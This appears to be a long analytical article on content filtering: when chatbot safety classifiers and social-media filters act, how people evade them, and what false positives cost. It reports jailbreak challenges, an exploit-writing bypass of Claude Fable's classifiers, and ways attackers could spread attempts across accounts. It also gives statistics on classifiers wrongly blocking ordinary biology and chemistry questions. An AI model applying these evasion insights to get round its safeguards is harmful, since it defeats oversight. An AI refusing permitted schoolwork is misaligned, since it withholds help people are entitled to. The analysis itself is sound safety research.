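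Sharma and colleagues regard this as a low rate, which it is as a share of all attempts. But the system missed only about 330 attempts, so late stops add at least a third to the number of harmful answers that reach users. If the service had held back each answer until it was complete, none of those 117 would have reached the user, because the classifier flagged them. Streaming therefore made this system slightly less safe than holding answers back, but let everyone read without waiting. Streaming's safety advantage is over a service that shows the whole answer before checking it, and nobody has measured that advantage in these experiments.

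### What can follow a flag

A classifier's score does nothing until the service acts on it. The main options leave the user with very different results.

| Response | What the user receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | The text written so far | A useful part of a harmful answer may already be there |
| Replace the answer | A standard message | The user may have read or saved the original |
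| Hand over to another model | A complete answer from a less capable model | Attackers can target the second model |
| Revise the answer | A safer answer from the same model | The model has to recognise the problem |

Stopping the output is the simplest response to a flag, but it treats a chemistry student whom the classifier has misjudged the same as an attacker. Replacing the output leaves a tidier screen but achieves little if the text has already appeared, as with the DeepSeek answers that vanished after users had seen them.

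Anthropic adopted the third option when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the queries that Fable's classifiers flag, which happens in under 5% of sessions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building cutting-edge AI. The service can also be set to refuse such requests instead.

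A handover is better for users whom the classifier has misjudged, because they still get a full answer. It also leaves the second model to withstand attacks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of the company's safety documents, reports that every successful attack in the company's own tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. This suggests that the classifiers kept attackers away from the stronger model's knowledge. It also means that the arrangement can be no safer than the fallback model and its own filters. The remaining risk is acceptable only if a weaker model's help is much less dangerous, which becomes harder to assume as fallback models improve each year.

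### Teaching the model to revise

None of those three responses improves the original model's own writing. Revision is the closest to an author editing her draft after a warning, and it requires training the model in advance.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained language models to produce a special marker when an answer was becoming unsafe. The software then discards everything before the marker, and the model begins again. The training examples showed an unsafe beginning, then the marker, then a safe answer. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness. The models also resisted four kinds of attack better, although the researchers had not trained them to do so.

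Backtracking alone does not stop users from seeing unsafe text. If the service displays each token immediately, the unsafe beginning appears before the model discards it, so the service still has to hold text back. Backtracking also relies on the model to detect its own unsafe output. An attack that causes the model to write something harmful may also keep it from detecting the harm, whereas a separate classifier provides a second check.

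OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in 2025, training the model to write a safe answer from the start. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), describe the problem with training a model either to comply or to refuse. Many questions in biology and computer security have both good and bad uses, and the model often cannot tell what the user intends. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intention. During training, each answer earns a reward that multiplies two scores:

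reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that breaks the safety rules earns nothing, however detailed or helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it hardly helps. The best strategy is often to give a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details, or to offer help with something safer.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model, and compared the two kinds of training in controlled experiments. Safe-completion training made answers more helpful overall and safer, especially for questions with both good and bad uses. When models trained this way did break the rules, their answers tended to be less harmful. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

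Safe-completion does not respond to a flag, since the model may never write anything for a classifier to catch. The two methods work at different points, so a service can use both. Anthropic lists feeding a classifier's signals into the model's choice of words as future research, and this is a possible way to combine them. A warning could then change the rest of the answer instead of ending it.

### What the companies use now

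Anthropic and OpenAI combine classifiers with limits on who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A researcher whom the classifiers keep interrupting can ask for different access instead of rewording her questions to avoid triggering them.

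A system card is a company's own account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, for the previous version, the company set its classifiers with a wider safety margin and testing found no jailbreak of critical severity. The wider margin should catch more attacks that come close to forbidden material, but it also stops more harmless work.

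OpenAI's filters also have two stages. Cunningham and colleagues explain that in the version OpenAI described in 2025, a fast classifier first picks out sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines those exchanges. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter is easier to build and harder to evade with innocent-sounding wording, but it also sends harmless exchanges, such as biology homework, to the second stage.

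OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, and added extra protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. At first, it gave only selected testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The improvement extends to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. In its discussion of alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

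### What is left for later checks

Some misuse is visible only across several answers, such as when a user asks a series of questions that are each acceptable but together amount to a dangerous project. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect this, however accurate it is. A later check can compare conversations, use a larger model or bring in a human reviewer, because it doesn't delay the answer.

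Such checks require the company to keep records. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable must allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days. This gives investigators time to review the answers that came before a suspicious one, but it means other users lose some privacy.

Failed attacks can also help identify attackers. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their attempts refused by the classifiers. The 198,000 attempts on the final system therefore included at least 9,900 refusals, and produced one high-risk jailbreak. On a live service, the company could suspend an account with hundreds of refusals long before its owner succeeded. Anthropic suggests monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. It didn't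 take these steps during the public challenge, so participants could keep refining their attacks against the same classifiers.

Those refusals were spread over many participants, and real attackers could also divide their attempts among many accounts. Someone who learns a working jailbreak from another person may make no failed attempts for the company to notice. The company would then have to recognise the harmful answer, and suspending the account would prevent only later ones.

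## How do people adapt to filters at each stage?

Immediate feedback helps well-meaning authors learn the rule, but it also helps people determined to evade the filter learn what it lets through. On Twitter, about a quarter of the replies that people revised after a warning kept the same swearing in disguised or shortened form. People also adapt to filters that act after posting, but more slowly and mostly in groups, whose members copy spellings that have worked for others.

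Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a Reddit user who learns from Post Guidance that a community forbids a certain word, then breaks the word up with punctuation. The same message would help an honest newcomer choose a different word, and Reddit can't know in advance which kind of user will read it.

Authors also have a reason to write as close to the limit of what a platform allows as they can. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, observed that engagement rises on average as a post approaches that limit, even when people say afterwards that they disliked the post. An author who knows exactly where the limit is therefore knows where a provocative post is likely to attract the most attention. People who attack language models also learn from a visible block, because it shows them that the safeguards detected that attempt.

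### What Twitter users changed

In the Twitter experiment, users revised 22% of the replies that triggered a warning. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 of these revisions with the original drafts and sorted them by type of change.

| What the author did | Revisions | Compared with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Removed swearing or another attack | 37 | Less offensive |
| Left the offensive part essentially unchanged | 23 | Equally offensive |
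| Disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 18 | Equally offensive |
| Abbreviated a swear word or phrase | 9 | Equally offensive |
| Swapped one attack for another | 9 | Equally offensive |
| Added an attack | 3 | More offensive |

The rows add up to 99, and the researchers put the equally offensive revisions at 60 instead of 59. The three researchers each labelled every revision, and all three agreed on 69. One found 28 revisions in which the author had removed the attack, while the other two found 36 and 37. The sample is small, so the true share of disguised swear words could be from about 12% to 27%.

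Not every failed revision was an attempt at evasion. Some of the 23 authors who left the offensive part alone may have misunderstood the warning and changed the wrong words. The 18 who disguised a swear word clearly understood which word was the problem, but some may have thought asterisks made it polite enough.

The researchers took these revisions from the first week of the experiment, when users had seen few warnings. The sample therefore can't show whether people disguised more words as they became familiar with the feature.

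### Could disguise explain the fall in offensive replies?

Twitter used the same classifier to decide when to show warnings and to count the offensive replies that people sent. If an author replaced some letters with asterisks and the new version scored below the threshold, the experiment counted one fewer offensive reply, even though any reader would have understood the insult.

The published figures give a rough limit on how much this could matter. The 109,501 users in the warning group wrote 212,848 eligible drafts and revised 22% of the warned ones:

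revisions per user = 212,848 × 0.22 ÷ 109,501 ≈ 0.43

Warned users sent 0.40 fewer offensive replies each than the control group. The next table shows how much of that drop would be illusory if the classifier had missed every revision of a given kind. It assumes that revisions in the first week were typical of all six weeks.

| Revisions that escape without becoming milder | Replies per user | Share of the measured drop |
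|---|---|---|
| Disguised words (18%) | 0.08 | 19% |
| Disguised and abbreviated words (27%) | 0.12 | 29% |
| All equally offensive revisions (60%) | 0.26 | 64% |

The last row is very pessimistic, because it assumes that the classifier missed insults the author had barely altered. Even the second row is probably too high. Twitter had trained the classifier on labelled tweets, where asterisks and abbreviations are common, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise many of them.

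The experiment's totals also suggest that disguised wording explains little of the measured drop. Cancelled replies and revisions that outside readers found inoffensive account for about 0.31 replies per user, and the fall in later eligible drafts accounts for another 0.12. Together they come to 0.43, slightly more than the measured drop. Adding 0.12 for disguised and abbreviated words would bring the total to 0.55, at the edge of the margin of error (about 0.26 to 0.54).

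However, people may also have learned to disguise words before the first warning could appear, in which case some of the fall in later drafts would also be illusory. If that entire fall were illusory, and every disguised or abbreviated revision had also escaped detection, disguise would explain about 60% of the measured drop. Katsaros and colleagues could have tested this by asking people to rate a random sample of later replies from both groups instead of relying on the classifier.

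### Trying the same comment again

According to Lang, 16% of the OpenWeb users who received a warning in January 2021 reposted their comment unchanged, down from 18% in the company's original trial. Simon explains that they did so by refreshing the page or by posting the text as a reply to an existing comment. OpenWeb interprets this as testing the filter, but some of these users may have thought that the site had failed to accept their comment.

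OpenWeb also compared hundreds of edited comments with the originals. Some commenters replaced or removed the offensive part, while others left out letters and put spaces between the rest. One commenter deleted the flagged comment and wrote a complaint about censorship instead. Simon also describes people who edited the wrong part, probably because they didn't understand what was wrong.

OpenWeb found less evasion than it expected. *Posting Content and Comments*, design advice from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, quotes the company's head of product, Ido Goldberg: "Obviously we did see some of that, but not as much as we thought." The quote does not include a figure.

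Lang reports that 58% of edited comments became acceptable in January 2021, compared with 54% in the original trial. OpenWeb's own moderation algorithm decided which edits were acceptable, so the increase could mean that people wrote milder comments or that they got better at disguising unacceptable ones.

### More removals by Reddit's moderators

Post Guidance did not significantly change removals by Reddit's human moderators, possibly because it discouraged some bad posts but helped others get past the automatic rules. To look for the second effect, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who had submitted a post. Among them, moderators removed 17.7% more contributions from guided users than from the control group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that both effects occurred.

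The result fits evasion, but guidance also changed who submitted a post. Across everyone in the experiment, moderator removals were only 2.7% higher in the guided group. If nearly all removals involved people who had submitted posts, about 13% fewer people submitted one in the guided group (1.027 ÷ 1.177 ≈ 0.87). Most of the 17.7% increase among people who submitted posts would then come from dividing a similar number of removals among fewer people.

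An invented example shows how this could happen without any evasion. Suppose 100 people in the control group submit posts and moderators remove 20 of the posts, or 0.20 per person. In the guided group, 13 of 100 similar people give up without posting, and AutoModerator would have removed their posts before a human had to act. Moderators still remove 20 posts, but from 87 people, which is 0.23 per person and 15% more than in the control group.

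The same totals are compatible with evasion. If moderators would have removed three posts by the 13 people who gave up, they must have removed three more posts by the remaining 87 than they would have without guidance. Even those extra removals don't necessarily involve bad faith. Someone may honestly add the missing question mark to a title, get past AutoModerator, and then lose the post because it breaks another rule that only a human can judge.

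Another comparison avoids the problem of who submitted because it includes people who gave up. Post Guidance raised removals by moderators 8% more in communities that had relied heavily on AutoModerator than in other communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that moderators there had copied their automatic rules into Post Guidance, where people acting in bad faith could study them. However, the difference has a p-value of 0.03, and the researchers ran 52 such tests (13 outcomes across four ways of dividing users or communities), so one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance.

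Reddit could get more direct evidence by keeping the draft that triggered a message and comparing it with the version the author submitted. Moderators could then judge whether the author had followed the rule or merely hidden the violation.

### Coded wording after a ban

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some popular hashtags that promoted eating disorders. People could still post the tags, so this was hiding rather than removal, but anybody who searched for one could see that Instagram had blocked it. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, led by Stevie Chancellor. People largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to almost identical spellings. They created hundreds of new tags from the 17 that Instagram had banned or marked with a warning, including 107 versions of a single tag.

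Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community's posts did. These comparisons don't establish the conclusion in the university's headline, that banning words makes the problem worse. The most committed members may have been the quickest to adopt the new tags, and a tag that people can't search for will attract less attention. Neither comparison shows how much of this material people would have posted or seen without the ban.

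The 2017 paper *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, gives better evidence that the ban caused the change in spelling. It compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. After the ban, the share of posts with an altered tag rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. On Twitter, the change was 3.4 points and could have been due to chance. The Twitter sample had only 4,043 posts, and the two services had somewhat different users, but a general fashion for odd spellings should have appeared on both.

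The researchers also measured how much each tag differed from its original spelling by counting the letters added, deleted or replaced. Changing "spoiler" to "spoylar" takes two replacements. Tags with four changes became much more common over time, while those with a single change did not. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received slightly more likes, so members had a social reason to use them as well as a practical one.

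Newcomers drove this trend. They used the most heavily altered tags when they arrived and then gradually returned to ordinary spellings, while the next newcomers went further still. The community could therefore become harder to filter without its individual members continually getting better at evasion. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used extreme spellings to prove that they belonged. If that was part of the reason, the spellings could have spread to people who had never had a post blocked. Alternatively, some "newcomers" may have been people whom Instagram had banned, now writing more cautiously from new accounts.

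### How far can people disguise a message?

Researchers now call such wording "algospeak". *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, gives examples such as "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. People who break no rules also use these words to discuss sensitive subjects. A member of a bereavement group may write "unalive" because she expects a filter to wrongly flag her message as harmful.

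Pro-eating-disorder communities still use altered spellings, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). In short videos, people can also convey the same ideas through images and sounds, which a text filter can't detect. The codes change quickly, and an event in popular culture can give an innocent reference a new meaning. The paper argues that banning individual terms keeps the codes changing, because people coin new terms to get around the bans.

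Disguising words to get past a filter can also make them hard for readers to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*) measured this trade-off with 20 false sentences about COVID-19. They used seven methods to disguise between about 10% and 50% of the words in each sentence, producing 700 versions. Seven language models then tried to identify the misinformation and, in a separate test, to reconstruct the original words.

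Disguising misinformation more heavily generally made it harder to detect, but it also made the original words harder to recover. When the researchers used code words, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original in only 40% of cases after one substitution. Half of the sentences escaped detection only after an average of 2.7 substitutions, so the meaning was usually lost before the filter failed. Altered spellings remained easier to read, but GPT-4o-mini detected more than 80% of those sentences even at the heaviest level of alteration.

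This experiment used language models in place of human readers, and people who know a code would understand it better than a model seeing it for the first time. Fillies and colleagues expect groups with more shared knowledge to tolerate heavier disguise. This would help explain how Instagram's closed community could keep altering its tags. A Twitter user insulting a stranger has less freedom to disguise the words, because the insult fails if its target can't read it.

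### Does silent hiding slow the learning?

A platform can hide posts without telling their authors, to try to keep people from learning about the filter. Users call this shadowbanning. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) explains that platform owners use shadowbanning when they expect people to evade open penalties, such as suspensions.

The Facebook study offers some evidence that this works for at least a week. The number of violations stayed almost the same after Facebook hid authors' comments, whereas the filter should have caught fewer if the authors had noticed and learned to disguise their later comments. They apparently didn't learn to behave better either. Violations did fall after a deletion with a warning, but that could be partly because authors learned to disguise them.

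Over time, many people come to suspect that a platform is hiding their posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Nicholas on how users diagnosed their own shadowbans. The most common sign was a drop in engagement, which 44% mentioned. The survey also found that 42% had used a second account to check whether their posts were visible.

Checking from a second account can show that a post has disappeared completely, but it is a poor test of reduced distribution. Views also fall when a post is dull or badly timed. Even so, interview studies have found users who treat a gap in views between two similar posts as proof of reduced distribution. Some TikTok creators have concluded that the platform buries posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics, and they change what they post to test and avoid the supposed penalty. Secrecy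 may therefore slow accurate learning and encourage people to adapt to rules that don't exist.

Hiding posts without notice is unfair mainly to honest users. Someone determined to evade a filter has a reason to open a second account and run tests, but a newcomer who broke a rule by accident may not suspect anything, so she can't correct her post or appeal against a mistake. The platform also loses any improvement that a notice would have brought. Grüning and Katsaros expect that hiding offensive posts and informing the people who wrote them would reduce the amount of offensive material, though their trials did not test this.

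As a compromise, a platform can tell the author which rule she broke and what it did, but not which words raised the score or by how much. This makes the filter harder to probe, but it also gives other users less help. OpenWeb's users, for instance, responded more often when the feedback was clearer.

### Making evasion harder

How much a platform should reveal about its filters depends on the rule. If titles must end in a question mark, secrecy achieves little, because an author who adds one to satisfy the filter has also complied with the rule. But a spammer who knows the forbidden words can replace them and post the same advertisement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend keeping rules against deliberate abuse in AutoModerator, which acts after submission, and using Post Guidance for people who want to comply.

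Limiting retries makes it harder for people to find a disguise by trial and error. If each new wording independently had a 20% chance of getting past a filter, five attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). OpenWeb allows one revision per comment for this reason. However, people who refreshed the page or posted the text elsewhere got another attempt, so a platform would also have to recognise near-identical comments by the same author.

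ADL also recommends a delay before an author can try again, and stronger penalties, such as suspension, for people who repeatedly try to trick the system. OpenWeb lets publishers suspend users who keep submitting a rejected comment. These measures are plausible, but neither ADL nor OpenWeb reports testing them. They would also affect people who edited the wrong part by mistake, so it would be better for a platform to explain the problem before counting a second failure against them.

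A check after posting can catch what the first one missed, provided it works differently. If two filters each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If both use the same list of words, a disguise that gets past one will get past the other, and the figure stays at 20%. On Reddit, the rules in Post Guidance and AutoModerator were often similar, which may be why human moderators had to deal with the posts that slipped through. Reports from readers are also useful, because people who understand a disguised insult aimed at them can report it.

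Retraining a classifier on disguised messages can help it catch disguises that people already use. Pre-posting warnings could supply examples, since the platform sees both the flagged draft and the author's revision. People would have to label the revisions first, because many really are milder and the classifier should learn not to flag those. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect machine learning to be harder to evade than fixed patterns of characters, but they tested only the patterns. Retraining also happens only after a new disguise appears, so communities that change their codes quickly will evade the classifier at least part of the time.

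A platform can also give people less reason to evade the filter. Chancellor suggested letting people search for pro-eating-disorder tags, rather than blocking the searches, but first showing them links to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also have suggested recovery-related terms in the search box in place of similar tags. People who can still search for the original word have less need for a new spelling, and the platform can still offer them help.

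## What do false positives cost at each stage?

A false positive does the least harm when the author sees it immediately and can ignore it, and the most when nobody learns of it. A platform can therefore show a dismissible warning on weaker evidence than it would need to delete a post, unless warnings become so frequent that people abandon acceptable posts or stop reading the warnings. The newest chatbot filters refuse very few requests overall, but their mistakes disproportionately affect people who work in biology, chemistry and computer security.

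### When harmful texts are rare

Suppose 1,000 of a million texts are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless texts. It flags 950 harmful texts and 999 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are mistakes. For 95% of its flags to be right, it could flag only 50 harmless texts, so its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%, a twentieth of the original.

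Far more of the same classifier's flags would be right on the replies in the Twitter experiment. About 3% of the replies control users sent were offensive by Twitter's measure, and at that rate roughly 97% of the flags would be right.

### How sure should a filter be before it acts?

An author who is wrongly warned loses a few seconds. If the platform blocks her draft instead, she keeps her text but has to reword it until it passes. If the platform deletes her published post, she loses something she thought was finished, and other people continue the conversation without it. When a classifier stops a chatbot's answer midway, the user gets only a fragment, and a program relying on the answer may fail.

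These costs can go into a simple formula. A filter should act on a text if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost it expects to impose:

*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

- *p* is the probability that the text is harmful.
- *H* is the harm that the text would do.
- *e* is the share of that harm that the intervention prevents.
- *C* is the cost of intervening against a harmless text.

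Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the filter should act:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *e* × *H*)

The next table sets *H* at 100 and uses invented costs. The 16% for a warning is roughly the share of Twitter's warnings that led people to cancel a reply or make it inoffensive.

| Intervention | Cost of a mistake (*C*) | Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Act if the probability of harm is above |
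|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible warning | 1 | 16% | 6% |
| Blocked draft | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Deleted post | 40 | 80% | 33% |

A warning prevents much less harm than a deletion, but a mistaken warning does so little harm that the platform can use one even when a text is probably harmless. If the possible harm is enormous, a filter should also stop answers that are probably harmless. For example, if a dangerous answer would do 100,000 units of harm, stopping it would prevent 90% of that, and a mistaken stop would do 20 units, the filter should act whenever the probability that the answer is dangerous is above about one in 4,500.

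Suppose the platform in the million-text example lowers its threshold in two steps. Each step catches some more harmful texts but many more harmless ones. The last two columns show the harm prevented minus the harm caused by mistakes.

| Texts flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Net benefit of warnings | Net benefit of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original threshold | 950 | 999 | +14,201 | +36,040 |
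| Added by the first step | 30 | 300 | +180 | −9,600 |
| Added by the second step | 10 | 1,000 | −840 | −39,200 |

Given these costs, the platform should delete texts in the first group, warn people writing texts in the second and leave the third alone. Warnings in the third group would cause a hundred small interruptions for each harmful text, which outweighs their benefit. The table also shows why average precision is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. After the first step, nearly half of all flagged texts are harmful, but only 9% of the texts added by that step are.

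A mistaken warning wastes more than a few seconds if it makes someone give up, and the lower completion rates on Reddit and Wikipedia suggest that some people do. If one in ten wrongly warned authors abandons a text worth 40 units, the average loss from a mistaken warning rises from 1 unit to 5. The platform should then warn only above 24%, and warning the second group would do more harm than good.

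False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. If people become so used to them that a warning prevents only 4% of the harm, the threshold rises from 6% to 20%, even if each false alarm still wastes only a few seconds.

Limiting the number of warnings may help, but it can also remove the ones people most need. In early data from Wikipedia's Tone Check, which flags promotional wording, editors reverted 24.7% of edits that triggered several warnings and 13.8% of those that triggered one. The Wikimedia Foundation decided not to set a limit in advance. It planned to add one if people abandoned many more edits and the increase came only from edits with many warnings.

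### The risk of checking again and again

If a streaming classifier makes 500 independent checks on a harmless answer and each has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance that it stops the answer is:

1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 4.9%

At the other extreme, if the classifier made the same decision at all 500 checks, the risk would stay at 0.01%. Real checks overlap, so the figure usually lies between the two. With independent checks, the developers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per check to keep the risk for the whole answer at 0.05%.

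The same arithmetic applies to software that calls a model many times to complete one task. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of requests, and the mistakes are independent, a task that needs 200 requests has about a 9.5% chance of being interrupted.

One remedy is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they trained the probe in Anthropic's newest classifier system. Suppose a classifier stops an answer when the average score of the last 16 tokens rises above 0. If 15 tokens score −4 and one odd token scores 8, the average is −3.25 and the answer continues. Averaging also delays the detection of harmful text. If harmless text scoring −4 is followed by harmful text scoring 3, the average does not rise above 0 until the tenth harmful token. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the system stores only one number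 between tokens.

A second check by a larger classifier also helps limit false positives. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, but the whole system flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged would have ended in a refusal. The second check matters most for scientists, because Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

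### How often do filters make mistakes?

The 95% precision that Katsaros and colleagues measured for Twitter's warnings comes from an incomplete sample. They drew 2,500 replies and asked five people to judge each one alongside the tweet it answered. The annotators could label only 1,929, partly because some users had deleted their replies or made them private. Even if every unlabeled reply was harmless, about 73% of the whole sample was toxic.

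If 5% of warnings were also mistaken during the experiment, Twitter showed about 10,600 mistaken warnings in six weeks, or roughly one for every ten of the 109,501 people involved. These people sent about 22 million replies, so a mistaken warning appeared roughly once in 2,000 replies. The filter's error rate would therefore be 5% as a share of warnings, or 0.05% as a share of replies.

Anthropic's published refusal figures need similar care because they measure different things. In 2025, the company reported that its classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals, and in 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system.

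| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals beyond those the model made on its own | Queries that the system flagged for refusal |
| Sample | 5,000 random Claude conversations | A month of live traffic, from 1 December 2025 |
| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

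The 2025 figure comes from a difference of only about 19 conversations, so chance could move it by almost 0.2 percentage points either way. The figure also depends on the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method with broader rules on weapons of mass destruction, they measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison by rebuilding the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused about a third less than that, whereas the headline figures suggest a nearly eightfold drop. Two intermediate versions refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but people found jailbreaks for them somewhat more often.

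Developers also choose these rates to some extent, by setting the classifier's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. None of the production figures is a true false-positive rate, because nobody checked how many of the refused requests were harmful.

Averages over all users also conceal large differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry:

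| Material | Harmless requests that the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions | 26.05% |
| Ordinary users' questions about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that the model refused on its own |

The classifiers blocked ordinary chemistry questions about nine times as often as they blocked conversations overall. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. This suggests that the classifiers often flagged advanced chemistry because they couldn't distinguish it from attacks.

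### Biology and security work in 2026

The clearest recent evidence on blocked legitimate work concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic warned at launch that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report of a small test, shows how broad the classifiers were. The tester gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

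| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about why natural selection favours tall giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Fable's safeguards were at fault rather than the wording of the questions. The test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, but enough to show that the safeguards did not separate schoolwork from dangerous research.

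Professional testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable handed over about 8% of the tasks in the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The smaller test found no blocks on computer security, perhaps because its questions were about concepts and didn't ask the model to do security work.

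Whether these blocks were mistakes depends on whose definition you use. Anthropic's system card on Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic had intended to block almost all biology at launch, so blocking the giraffe question was not a false positive by that definition, though it plainly was one to a student who needed the answer.

When Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier in August, it defended the broad filter by writing that perfecting the safeguards first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. This argument is reasonable for people outside biology, who got a better model sooner. Biologists gained little at first, but they could still use the older model.

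Security work became harder soon after the launch. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government then imposed export controls and that Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Before restoring access on 1 July, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

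Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration that the new classifier blocked. An attacker could therefore get the same help elsewhere, so *e* in the formula was close to zero. On that basis alone, the classifier's benefit didn't justify its false positives. But Anthropic also had to consider the risk of losing permission to offer the model at all, which would have harmed its users far more than some interrupted debugging.

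Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that, besides the drop in biology interruptions, some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. By then the interruptions also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

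After the August update, Anthropic still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. A better classifier may not solve this problem, because the same request can come from a scientist or an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

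### Who bears the mistakes?

Errors can also fall more heavily on people who write differently. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts overall. If 5% of those posts are in a dialect and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, the rate for everyone else is only about 0.05%. Speakers of the dialect receive half of all the false alarms, even though the overall rate is very low.

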